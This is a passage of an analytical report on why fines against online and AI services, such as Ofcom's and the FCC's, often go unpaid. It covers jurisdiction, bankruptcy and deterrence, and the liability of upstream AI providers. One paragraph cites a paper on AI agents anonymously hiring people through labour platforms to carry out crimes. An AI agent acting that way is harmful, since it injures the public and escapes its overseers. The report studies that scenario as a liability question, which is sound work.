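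Ofcom's collection rate could change just as suddenly. So far Ofcom has mostly pursued small overseas services, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. If Ofcom fined a large platform £100 million and the platform paid, the rate would jump from 2% to about 94%, but Ofcom would be no more likely to collect from an anonymous website in another country. The 2% rate is therefore a reasonable guide to fines on small overseas services, but not to Online Safety Act fines in general.

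Every rate in the table overstates the chance that someone who breaks the rules will pay a fine, because the rates include only offenders whom a regulator identified, investigated and fined. By March 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into 94 sites and fined five providers, some of which ran several sites. An unknown number of others had escaped investigation.

### How far the record applies to AI

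Most of these cases don't involve AI. Many of Ofcom's largest fines were for pornography sites without age checks, and most of the FCC's were for recorded messages about things like car warranties. But whether a regulator can collect a fine depends mainly on who owes the money and where they keep it, and little on the technology. In this respect, the operator of an offshore nudification site is much more like the operator of an offshore pornography site than like a large AI developer. The regulator should expect to collect very little from either operator unless it can find their assets.

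Applying the same 2% to AI companies in general would be a mistake. A large developer with offices and customers in the UK is more like Virgin Media, and the baseline suggests that it would pay once any appeals were over. Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* makes a similar point about robocalls, quoting a lawyer's view that fines can deter "legitimate companies that have real assets in the US." The location of those assets is important. Clearview AI had money and a known address, but it still left fines from European regulators unpaid.

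It is harder to predict how much of their fines careless AI start-ups would pay. If one were fined for leaking its customers' data, the ICO might be less likely to collect than its 85% record on data breaches suggests, because many of the companies behind those fines were probably older and richer than a typical start-up. A young company that has spent its investors' money can go into liquidation as easily as a claims-management firm, so the collection rate for start-ups may be closer to the 15% that those firms paid.

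Regulators may collect an even smaller share of fines for deliberate AI misuse than they have for robocalls. The FCC had identified the people it fined, and its reports to Congress name them and their companies, but the government still collected almost nothing from them. Collecting from operators who hide behind shell companies would be even harder.

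## Why do the fines go unpaid?

To collect a fine, a regulator has to identify the operator, serve it with notice, wait for the payment deadline, get a court to confirm the judgment debt and find assets to seize. If the assets are abroad, it must also persuade a court there to recognise the debt. If any step fails, the fine can go unpaid. If all six steps were needed and each had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the regulator would collect only about a quarter of its fines.

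Each kind of judgment-proof offender tends to stop the process at a particular point. The police can find the man with the voice cloner and serve him with papers, but he has nothing to seize. A shell company stops the regulator at the first step. A regulator may win a judgment against a company with all its assets abroad, but no court will then collect the debt. An insolvent start-up has assets, but its other creditors have claims on them too. A large developer whose model causes a catastrophe may pay its fine in full and still be unable to compensate the victims.

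### Shell companies and thin registers

A company is legally separate from its owners, so normally only the company owes its fines. Even if a regulator learns who the owners are, it cannot simply take their savings.

Ofcom often does not learn who runs or controls the companies it fines. In the UK, a company has to tell the public register who its directors are and who controls it, but some countries require much less. When a company has no UK assets, Ofcom says it often needs help from law enforcement agencies and private specialists abroad to identify people and assets it can act against. It also needs a named individual to serve with court papers.

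In December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million because its pornography sites lacked effective age checks. Ofcom can write to the company at an address in Belize, but cannot tell from the address who receives the sites' income or where they bank. If investigators did trace the owners, the owners could move the websites to a new company and leave the old one owing the fine with no assets to pay it.

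### Clearview AI

A company can have a public name and address and still avoid being served with legal papers. Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had paid none of this €95.7 million by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025).

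Clearview lists its legal address in New York, so the Greek regulator sent its notice through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate there. In September 2024 the consulate recorded that no one representing Clearview had come to collect it. Italy also tried its New York consulate and got no reply, and the Italian state's lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Clearview never appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR required, so the regulators had no one there to serve.

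Clearview argues that the regulators had no power to fine it. In response to the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. But the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and the regulators concluded that this included Clearview because of its face database. Clearview's former chief executive has said that the company could not delete French people's data because it can't tell from a public photograph whether someone is French. For the same reason, it could not have kept French people out of the database.

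In the UK, the jurisdiction argument succeeded at first. The ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but the next year a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. Even if the ICO wins the rest of the case, it will have established only that Clearview owes the money, and will still have to find assets to seize.

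Greece did not even begin to collect its fine. The tax authority would normally do so, but the data regulator told Solomon that it could not start the procedure because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. Greek officials had never expected Clearview to pay. They had considered a formal reprimand, but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

Americans who sued Clearview did better, winning a settlement that a federal judge in Illinois approved in March 2025. It gave people whose faces were in the database a 23% stake in the company, valued at about $52 million, because Clearview did not have the cash to pay them. European regulators might therefore not recover the full €95.7 million even if American courts helped collect the fines.

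The Dutch regulator has turned to those it can reach. It warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and it began investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Campaigners have also filed a criminal complaint in Austria.

### Why courts refuse to collect another country's fines

American courts have declined to enforce foreign penalties for two centuries. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, and private if it gives a remedy to the injured person. A fine for running a website without age checks is probably penal under that test, while an award of damages to a woman whose face appears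 in a fake nude is private.

British courts follow a similar rule. The Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act 1933, which lets them enforce judgments from certain countries, excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. When Ofcom asks a foreign court to collect a fine, it is asking for something a British court would not normally do for a foreign regulator.

The usual justification for enforcing foreign private judgments but not foreign fines is that a court can settle what one person owes another without taking a side on any government's policy, whereas collecting a fine carries out a foreign government's policy. If courts enforced only the fines they approved of, judges would be ruling on the merits of other countries' laws, which most of them would rather leave to diplomats. Courts avoid this problem by refusing all foreign fines.

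The rule caused fewer problems when Marshall wrote, because someone who broke a country's laws had usually been in that country and often had property there. Today the operator of a nudification site can harm people in fifty countries without visiting any of them. Governments can override the rule by agreeing in a treaty to collect each other's fines, as EU members do for some penalties. According to a 2021 study that Solomon cites, written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad without such a treaty. The study suggested formal agreements with foreign regulators in the meantime. No treaty covers GDPR fines on American companies.

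Turning the fine into a judgment debt at home does not avoid the rule. A foreign court will generally look at what the debt is for and still treat it as a fine, even after a London judge has confirmed it.

Private judgments can also fail, for a different reason. In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a US court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech. A British victim of a nudification site would first need to know whom to sue. If she won damages, she would have a better chance of enforcing the judgment in the United States than Ofcom would of enforcing a fine, because her claim is private and the United States made it a crime in 2025 to publish such images without consent.

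### 4chan v. Ofcom

The most publicized case under these rules involves the American message board 4chan, although it is not an AI company. 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in the UK. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for failing to provide information, plus daily penalties that totalled £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines of £450,000 for having no effective age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 over its assessment of the risks from illegal content and £20,000 over its terms of service.

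4chan and the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another forum, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from applying the Online Safety Act to them. Among other objections, 4chan argued that Ofcom's notices had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had sent them by email, bypassing a treaty between the UK and the United States (Katten's *dear ofcom your case is legally void* sets out the argument).

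Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom is close enough to the British government to be protected by the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally prevents people from suing foreign governments in American courts, except over commercial activity. He found that the exception did not apply because Ofcom had been acting as a regulator. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether anyone could enforce its fines in the United States. According to the extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), he expressly took no view on whether Ofcom had violated any American's rights.

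Ofcom won, but the judge also commented on what would happen if it tried to collect. He thought Ofcom would probably need an American court to enforce the fine, because 4chan has no presence outside the United States. He noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and that they are not necessarily required to enforce penal ones in any case. He did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts.

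Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, writes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that Ofcom cannot enforce the Online Safety Act in America and has now admitted it. He cites Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a committee of MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would eventually have to accept that the money was beyond its reach. Her statement was conditional and falls short of conceding defeat. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News (*And finally… spin your wheels*).

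Byrne is probably right that Ofcom won't get the money, but the constitutional argument may be weaker than he suggests for the largest fine, £450,000. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so an American judge might see nothing unconstitutional in the aim of that fine. The rule against foreign penalties is a bigger obstacle, since it applies however reasonable the fine is. According to Byrne, neither side had argued that point before the judge raised it.

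### The GRANITE Act

A bill in Congress would put much of this into statute. Michael Rulli, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced the GRANITE Act in August 2026, shortly before the 4chan ruling. It would bar American courts from recognising or enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that enforces a "foreign censorship law."

The bill would also remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit. An American company could sue Ofcom as soon as it received a demand, but it could win only a declaration that the demand was unenforceable. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), which supports the bill, prefers this remedy to the one in an earlier Wyoming version, which offered damages of $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. The Wyoming bill passed the state House 46 to 12 and then stalled in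 the state Senate.

The federal bill had a counterpart in the US Senate by October, according to a post by Byrne that Tsai quotes. Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, still described the federal bill as a proposal on 18 November. In *Republican congressman and Trump ally introduces bill to exempt US websites*, the Free Speech Union does not expect this version to become law but thinks a similar one could go forward with support from the Trump administration. A rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also let Americans sue foreign regulators.

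Neither bill would much affect a fine that American courts would already refuse to collect. In *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026), that bill's promoter describes the ban on enforcement as confirming what judges do now. The new right to sue could matter more. By April 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with American addresses, according to the Office of Congressman Davidson, and Byrne counts only four public refusals. If the others cooperated because they feared a fine, a cheap way to have the demands declared unenforceable could lead more of them to refuse.

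How much the bill would protect people who misuse AI depends on how it defines censorship. R Street Institute says the definition covers laws that would conflict with the First Amendment if the United States had passed them. A British fine on a nudification site might well fall outside that definition, but the older rule against foreign penalties would still be an obstacle to Ofcom collecting it.

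### One agency fines and another collects

Fines also go unpaid when the offender lives in the country that imposed them. Many of the robocallers the FCC fined were in the United States, but the FCC depends on the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines. The department's lawyers decide whether to bring each case, and if they do, they have to prove the violation again in federal court.

The two agencies have different reasons to act. The FCC can announce a $225 million fine on the day it issues the order. The Justice Department would have to spend months proving a case that another agency has already investigated, perhaps to win a judgment against someone with a few thousand dollars. The same lawyers could be working on a fraud case with money left to recover. Dropping the case may be sensible, but each time the department does so, other robocallers have less reason to fear an FCC fine.

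Letting the FCC sue for its own fines would remove the handover to the Justice Department, but it would not give robocallers the money to pay. Ofcom can already sue for its fines in the British courts without another agency, yet it has collected almost nothing from services overseas.

### What happens to fines and victims in a bankruptcy

When an American company files for bankruptcy, the law immediately halts most lawsuits against it and most attempts to collect its debts. A regulator can usually continue a case to establish that the company broke the rules and how much it owes, but the regulator then has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

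Secured lenders are paid first from the assets that back their loans, such as the company's equipment or software. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain debts that the law favours, including some wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors follow, including suppliers, landlords and usually the people the company injured. If the company is being wound up, fines that do not compensate anyone for a loss rank behind all of these, and only the owners reliably rank lower. The order is less rigid when a company reorganises, but a creditor can still insist on receiving at least what it would get in a winding-up.

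Suppose a failed AI company's assets sell for $30 million. A secured lender takes $10 million, and legal costs and priority debts take another $5 million. The remaining $15 million is shared between victims, who are owed $40 million, and suppliers, who are owed $10 million. Each gets 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $12 million, the suppliers receive $3 million, and nothing is left to pay the regulator's $20 million fine.

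If the fine ranked equally with the other unsecured debts, as a regulator's fine on a company generally does in the UK, each unsecured creditor would get about 21 cents on the dollar. The regulator would collect $4.3 million, of which $3.4 million would otherwise have gone to the victims and the rest to the suppliers. The owners would lose nothing more, because they were already getting nothing. A fine collected from an insolvent company therefore reduces what its creditors receive, and under the American ranking they avoid that loss because the fine goes unpaid.

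Before its bankruptcy in October 2026, Character.AI had ordinary business debts and also faced lawsuits from families. The best-known suit came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) describes how she sued the company, its two founders and Google for negligence, wrongful death and other claims. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage.

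In January 2026, before a jury had decided the case, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle it, along with several similar cases against Character.AI and Google. They did not publish the terms.

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction for its assets with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Even if no lenders or lawyers had to be paid first, $32 million would cover at most 64% of the company's debts of over $50 million. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets without the old debts, so the chatbot service can continue under a new owner while anyone with an unpaid claim over past harm has to seek payment from the sale money.

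Any family that still had an unpaid settlement or unfinished lawsuit against Character.AI in October would normally have become an unsecured creditor. The bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect other defendants, so a family with a live claim against Google, which can afford to pay, could continue to pursue that claim.

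## When does a fine still change behaviour?

Ofcom judges its fines by whether companies change what they do, so it does not regard an unpaid fine as a failure. Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, quote its then director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater: "We don't measure success through fines and the amount we recover." Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave MPs much the same answer in October 2026, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The argument is reasonable, because if a £1 million fine makes a pornography company check its visitors' ages, children are better protected whether or not the Treasury receives the money.

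At the same hearing, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that four of the offending sites had blocked visitors from the UK and three were still running unchanged, according to the political website Guido Fawkes, which Tsai quotes. If only three of the 11 providers that Ofcom fined changed nothing, up to eight may have changed their service, while only two paid. But these figures don't show that the fines caused the changes.

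### Itai Tech and Undress.cc

Itai Tech, a UK-registered company that ran the nudification site Undress.cc, is the clearest example of AI misuse among the companies Ofcom has fined. According to its *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), Ofcom fined the company for failing to keep children away from pornography, not for making fake nudes of people who had not consented. With good age checks, Undress.cc could have met that duty and gone on making fake nudes for adult customers.

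Ofcom opened its investigation on 9 May 2025. Itai Tech soon began blocking visitors with UK internet addresses. It did not answer Ofcom's formal request for information until Ofcom had provisionally found against it in September. In November Ofcom fined it £50,000 over age checks and £5,000 for answering late. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026.

Itai Tech put the block in place months before it was fined, so at most it was reacting to the prospect of a fine. Ofcom (2025) took the block into account when it set the amount. The law firm Slaughter and May contrasts Itai Tech's £50,000 fine with the £1 million and £800,000 that Ofcom imposed on two other companies for similar failings. A discount of that size gives a company a strong reason to cooperate early only if it expects to pay the fine.

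Itai Tech had more reason than most to expect that it would be made to pay, because it was a British company and Ofcom could have gone to a British court without asking a foreign one for help. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports that the company had also recently applied to close by striking itself off the UK company register. Creditors can object to such an application, so paying £55,000 may have been the quickest way for the owners to end the matter.

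### The fine or the investigation?

The order of events helps separate the effect of a fine from that of the investigation before it. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Youngtek Solutions GBP 600'000*, for example, dates the end of Youngtek's breach to September 2025, eight months before the company was fined. The table compares that case with four others.

| Provider | Breach ended | Ofcom fined it | Paid by October 2026 |
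|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | Soon after 9 May 2025 | November 2025 | Yes |
| Youngtek | September 2025 | May 2026 | No |
| Xgroovy | November 2025 | September 2026 | No |
| AVS Group | December 2025 | December 2025 | No |
| First Time Videos | After 15 June 2026 | June 2026 | Yes |

Three of the five had stopped breaking the rule long before Ofcom fined them. Other companies changed their behaviour without any fine. Ofcom closed its case against Trendio, which ran 11 pornography sites, after the company showed that it had tried in good faith to comply by the deadline. Several file-sharing services either blocked the UK or began checking uploads against known images of child abuse. Ofcom credits these changes to its enforcement programme.

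This fits what Griffiths told Hoddinott and Storey, that companies start to comply once Ofcom investigates them. Fines still play a part, because companies fear an investigation partly for what may follow it, though a fine is only one possible consequence.

AVS Group, the pornography company with an address in Belize, changed its sites within days of a fine it never paid. On 3 December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS £1 million, plus £50,000 for ignoring a request for information. It also set two daily penalties: £1,000 a day from 6 December until AVS had effective age checks, and £300 a day until it gave Ofcom a full list of its websites. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025), the first penalty stopped at £8,000 because AVS added age checks to all 18 sites under investigation. The second ran for its full 60 days and reached £18,000.

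AVS must have known about the decision, although Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* notes that the BBC had wondered whether it did, since many companies share the Belize address. If AVS had been worried about the money, it would have had a reason to stop both penalties, but it stopped only the one for age checks. The most likely explanation is that a court might block a site for continuing to show pornography to children, but would be less likely to block one over an unanswered letter. A full list of its websites would also have given Ofcom more sites to investigate.

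The threat of a block adds a term to the earlier calculation. Suppose that a site earns u a year from UK visitors, that complying would cost it c, and that b is the chance of a court blocking it if it does not comply. It complies if

c < b·u + q·min(F, y)

A company with no reachable assets has a y of zero, so the fine does not affect its decision and only the risk of a block matters. If UK visitors bring in £100,000, age checks would cost £40,000 in lost custom, and the chance of a block is 50%, the company expects to lose £50,000 by refusing. It therefore adds the checks, whether the fine is £1 million or £10. Once it has complied, it has no reason to pay the fine, because Ofcom cannot seek a block over an unpaid fine alone, as Griffiths told the Lords committee. AVS behaved much as this calculation predicts.

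The threat of a court-ordered block explains geo-blocking less well, because a company that blocks the UK itself gives up all the UK income the order might have taken away. It needs some further reason, such as legal bills, a growing debt or the fear that a court will also order payment firms to drop it.

First Time Videos, an American pornography company, is the best evidence that a fine can change the behaviour of a company abroad. It ignored Ofcom's letters in January and May 2025. By August it had put its content behind a paywall, but the paywall accepted debit cards, which children can hold. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) found that the breach was continuing in June 2026, a year into the investigation, and imposed an £80,000 fine. By the end of September the company had paid the fine, blocked access from the UK and promised proper age checks, according to Ofcom's *Investigation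 into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* (2025). Its £80,000 and Itai Tech's £55,000 make up all of the £135,000 that Ofcom had received.

American courts would probably not have made First Time Videos pay the fine. Its two sites together had only about 13,000 UK visitors a month, so the fine came to roughly £6 per monthly visitor. The company may have wanted to return to the British market without an unpaid debt. It also faced a possible block and a penalty of £100 a day, so even in this case the fine was not the only pressure.

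None of this works on an operator that objects to the law itself. Byrne writes that 4chan has already "priced in" a UK block and considers it worth accepting.

Bad publicity probably matters more to large companies. Cheshire named X, the social media company, as one that had changed its behaviour. Ofcom opened an investigation into X after a public outcry over its Grok chatbot, and X altered Grok while the investigation was still open. X faced angry politicians and users as well as the regulator, so it is hard to say which prompted the change.

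A fine may also affect companies that never receive one. Slaughter and May point out that Ofcom's penalty guidelines make deterrence the central objective of a fine, but counting how many fined companies later comply can't measure the effect on other companies. A study of American paper mills provides better evidence. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had seen that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-financial sanctions had no detectable effect. However, a paper mill can't move to Belize to avoid a fine, and its owners expect to pay. Operators who see that nine out of 11 providers have not paid may conclude that the regulator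 isn't serious.

### What a UK block leaves open

Ofcom counts a geo-block as a success, and for age checks it mostly is one, because the law is meant to protect children in the UK from what a site shows them, and a site they can't open does them little harm. Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act* warns that geo-blocking is not foolproof. Visitors can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Figures reproduced by the website Melon Farmers show that daily use of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million people when age checks became compulsory in July 2025, then fell below 1 million by the end of October, though nobody knows how many of these users were children.

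A nudification site harms the person in the photograph, who may never visit it. If Undress.cc blocks UK visitors but runs elsewhere, a man in Madrid can still upload a picture of a woman in Manchester. The block deters some British users, which protects the people they know, but women in other countries are no safer from users in those countries. Ofcom says neither it nor the British courts can use blocking powers to shut a site down worldwide.

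A site can also reverse a geo-block in minutes. When Ofcom closed the Itai Tech case, it made no finding that the company was complying and said it would keep monitoring the block. Griffiths has asked for the power to seek court orders against services that have geo-blocked the UK or gone offline but could easily return.

Compliance by individual companies is also an incomplete measure because their users can go elsewhere. Pornhub told the BBC that its UK visitors had fallen by 77% since it introduced age checks. Some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs, and others had probably found sites without checks. When Ofcom chose 20 more pornography sites to investigate in November 2025, it gave particular weight to user numbers, including sharp rises in traffic since the checks became law.

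Evidence on outcomes is discouraging so far. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cites an Ofcom report which found that, nine months after the duties to protect children began, children were encountering harmful content about as much as before. Harmful content includes far more than pornography, so age checks may have reduced children's exposure to pornography without changing the overall figure. Even so, Ofcom asks people to judge it on outcomes, and it needs better outcomes than these.

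### Unpaid fines and dangerous mines

Mining provides a longer record of what happens when inspections continue but fines go unpaid. In 2014 the American broadcaster NPR and the trade publication *Mine Safety and Health News* investigated US mines that had not paid their federal safety penalties. They used 20 years of government records on fines, payments, violations and injuries.

About 2,700 mine owners owed nearly $70 million in overdue fines. Mines with overdue fines had a 50% higher injury rate than mines that paid. In the years they were behind on payments, they reported close to 4,000 injuries, including accidents that killed 25 workers, and committed more than 130,000 further violations.

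The comparison can't show that leaving the fines uncollected made the mines more dangerous. An owner who is short of money may both skimp on roof supports and leave fines unpaid. The mines with unpaid fines may also have been of a riskier type, since an underground coal mine is more dangerous than a gravel pit even when both are well run. To isolate the effect of collection, researchers would have to follow similar mines before and after the government began pursuing the debts of some of them.

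The findings still count against a strong version of Ofcom's claim. By law, federal inspectors visit every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year, which is far more attention than Ofcom can give a website. The owners who did not pay went on breaking the rules after they had been inspected, found in breach and fined. Their mines were also in known places, so the government could have tried to seize property.

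### Punishing the people behind the company

When an offender's wealth limits the fine, the state can also threaten prison. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should first raise fines as far as the offender's wealth allows, and add prison only if the fine is still too small to deter. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so society as a whole loses little. Prison makes the offender worse off without making anyone richer, and taxpayers have to pay for it.

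The nudification site from the earlier example earned £60,000 a year. If the state can collect only £50,000 from its operator, no fine can deter him. Suppose the chance of punishment is 20% and he would give up £100,000 to avoid a year in prison. The total punishment has to feel worse than losing £300,000, because a 20% chance of losing that much equals what the site earns. The fine accounts for £50,000, so the prison sentence has to account for the other £250,000, which takes two and a half years. A prison place in England and Wales costs more than £50,000 a year, so imprisoning each operator who was not deterred would cost taxpayers at least £125,000, on top of the trial.

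The deterrent effect of prison depends on detection as much as that of a fine does. If the chance of punishment were 2%, the same calculation would require a sentence of more than 29 years, which no court would impose for running such a site. The length of the sentence makes no difference to an operator whom nobody can identify.

The state can fine directors personally. Since December 2018, the UK Information Commissioner's Office has been able to fine the directors of a nuisance-call company up to £500,000 each if they agreed to the calls or allowed them through neglect. Before that, a director could wind up a company that owed a fine and start making calls again through a new one. Personal liability means a fine can be recovered from the director's house and savings, even after the company is wound up.

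The power to fine directors had no obvious effect on payment at first. The SMS Works' 10.7% collection rate for nuisance-call fines comes from the period just after the power took effect, though it rests on only a few fines. The power also achieves little until the regulator uses it. The government can ask a court to ban someone from running UK companies for up to 15 years. A ban works even if the director has no money, but it doesn't stop a director who can set up the next company in a country such as Belize.

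In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview AI and its managers. EU law leaves criminal penalties for data offences to each member state, and Austria allows up to a year in prison for some deliberate misuse of personal data. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and they may decide not to. If they did bring charges, Clearview's executives would risk arrest whenever they travelled to Europe, even if the company kept its money elsewhere.

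Travel mattered in the case of Anthony Rotondo, who posted deepfake sexual images of women on the website MrDeepfakes. He was living in the Philippines when an Australian court ordered him to remove the images, and he replied that the order meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. Police arrested him when he came to Australia in 2023, and a court fined him for contempt. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a further A$343,500. Rotondo did not run the site, and he had posted images under a name that the authorities could trace.

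If an operator stays in their home country, foreign prosecutors have to ask for extradition. Countries normally agree only if the conduct is a serious enough crime in both places, and some never hand over their own citizens. Running a pornography site without age checks is unlikely to qualify in the United States. Sharing a fake nude without consent is a crime in both the United States and the UK. But the operator of a nudification tool may give the image only to the customer who ordered it, so prosecutors might struggle to prove that the operator shared it.

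Criminal courts also require stronger proof than regulators do. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the political consultant whom the FCC fined $6 million for the AI-voiced robocall.

### Conditions under which a fine should work

A fine should change an offender's behaviour if the offender can be found, would lose more by paying than by complying, and can't start again under another name. Regulators could check several predictions that follow from this.

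If fines change behaviour because the regulator can reach a company's assets, companies with assets in the UK should end their breaches sooner than overseas companies that face the same risk of being blocked. Ofcom has fined too few companies with UK assets under the Online Safety Act to compare the two groups yet. If they behaved alike, the investigation or the threat of a block would probably be the main reason companies end their breaches.

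The effect of a fine also depends heavily on whether the offender can run a lawful version of the business. A pornography site can add age checks and keep many of its customers. Where the law bans nudification tools, the operator of a nudification site has no lawful version to offer, so after a fine it will probably close, block users there or reappear under a new name. Investigators could check whether operators reappear by looking for the same software, branding or payment accounts on new sites in the months after a site closes.

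To measure deterrence, Ofcom would have to look at sites it has never contacted. It could check a random sample before and after it announces a large fine, and again after it collects one. If announcements alone reduce breaches, the unpaid fines have deterred some sites. If breaches fall only after Ofcom collects, its 2% collection rate is a much more serious problem than Ofcom has suggested.

Lastly, the offender has to lose something by refusing to pay. Griffiths has asked Parliament to let Ofcom seek court orders for unpaid fines alone, either to block a service or to cut off its UK income. If Parliament agrees, companies like AVS, which have complied and may still earn money in the UK, will probably begin to pay. Companies that have already geo-blocked the UK probably won't, unless they hope to return, because they have no UK income left to lose.

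## Should the companies that supply the AI pay for what their customers do?

An operator with no assets to seize still has to get its AI from somewhere. If the law made the upstream provider pay whatever its customers could not, victims could sue the provider even when the operator was an offshore shell company. The provider would also have a reason to prevent harm. It could build in safeguards that protect everyone, check who its customers are before selling to them, and charge the risky ones more.

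The automated legal service from the earlier example shows how the charge would work, again in thousands of pounds. The operator has 40 in reachable assets and spends 1 on care, which leaves a 5% risk of an error that costs its users 1,000. If the error happens, the operator pays 40 and the provider owes the other 960. The provider therefore expects to pay 5% of 960, or 48 a year, and has to add 48 to its normal price to break even. The operator's total expected cost is now 1 for care, 2 in damages and 48 for the charge, or 51, which equals the service's cost to society. An owner who gets a benefit of 30 from the service would have opened it when it cost them only 3, but won't at 51.

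The operator pays the charge of 48 however much checking it does, so the charge gives it no reason to raise its care level above 1. If the provider could see the checking, it could charge careful operators less. At a care level of 9, the risk is 1% and the provider expects to pay only 9.6. The operator's total cost would then be 19, made up of 9 for care, 0.4 in expected damages and 9.6 for the charge. It would choose that level of care, and the service worth 30 would open and run carefully. A provider that can't see the checking has to charge every operator as if it were careless. This keeps out every service worth between 19 and 51, even though each would do more good than harm if run carefully.

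Liability also gives the provider a reason to reduce the risk itself. Suppose it could add an automatic check of filing deadlines that costs 5 and halves the risk at any level of care. A provider that owes nothing for errors has little reason to add the check, but owing 960 for an error would give it one. The operator would respond by reducing its care from 1 to about 0.4, so the risk would fall to 3.5% rather than 2.5%. The cost to society would still drop from 51 to about 41.

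With a nudification site, the provider doesn't need to know how careful the operator is. The site in the earlier example earned 60 a year. If it did 1,000 of harm and victims recovered a tenth of that from the provider, the provider would have to charge the site 100 to cover the loss, and the site would no longer be worth running. This would work without anyone finding the operator, but someone would have to show whose model made the images, which can be difficult. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release describes a duty to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, but a label showing that an image is AI-generated need not identify whose AI made it.

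Sometimes the developer is the only party anyone can find. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. The user may be anonymous, and the people hired may not know what they are part of. The paper proposes strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. The usual objection is that a developer can't predict what an autonomous system will do. Under strict liability, a developer can be liable for a harm it didn't foresee. But it can't take precautions against a harm it can't foresee, so liability would mainly affect whether it releases the system at all.

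### How upstream liability can reduce care

The calculation above assumes that the operator can pay the 48 and still have 40 to lose, for instance because it raises its prices. If the charge comes out of that 40, the operator has less to lose and can become less careful than before. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed this for banks that lend to hazardous businesses. American courts had begun to use the 1980 Superfund law to make some lenders pay for cleaning up toxic sites when their borrowers went bankrupt.

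His argument carries over to the legal service. Suppose an operator will have 100 at the end of the year if there is no accident, and pays its provider then. Without upstream liability, it would lose 100 in an accident, so it chooses care of about 2.2 and runs a risk of 3.2%. If the provider is liable for the other 900, it needs to collect 37.5 from the operator in every year without an accident, because after an accident the operator has nothing left. The operator then keeps only 62.5 in a good year. With less to lose, it cuts its care to 1.5, and the risk rises to 4%. The provider breaks even, since a 96% chance of receiving 37.5 and a 4% chance of paying 900 are both worth 36. Provider liability therefore compensates victims in full but makes accidents more likely.

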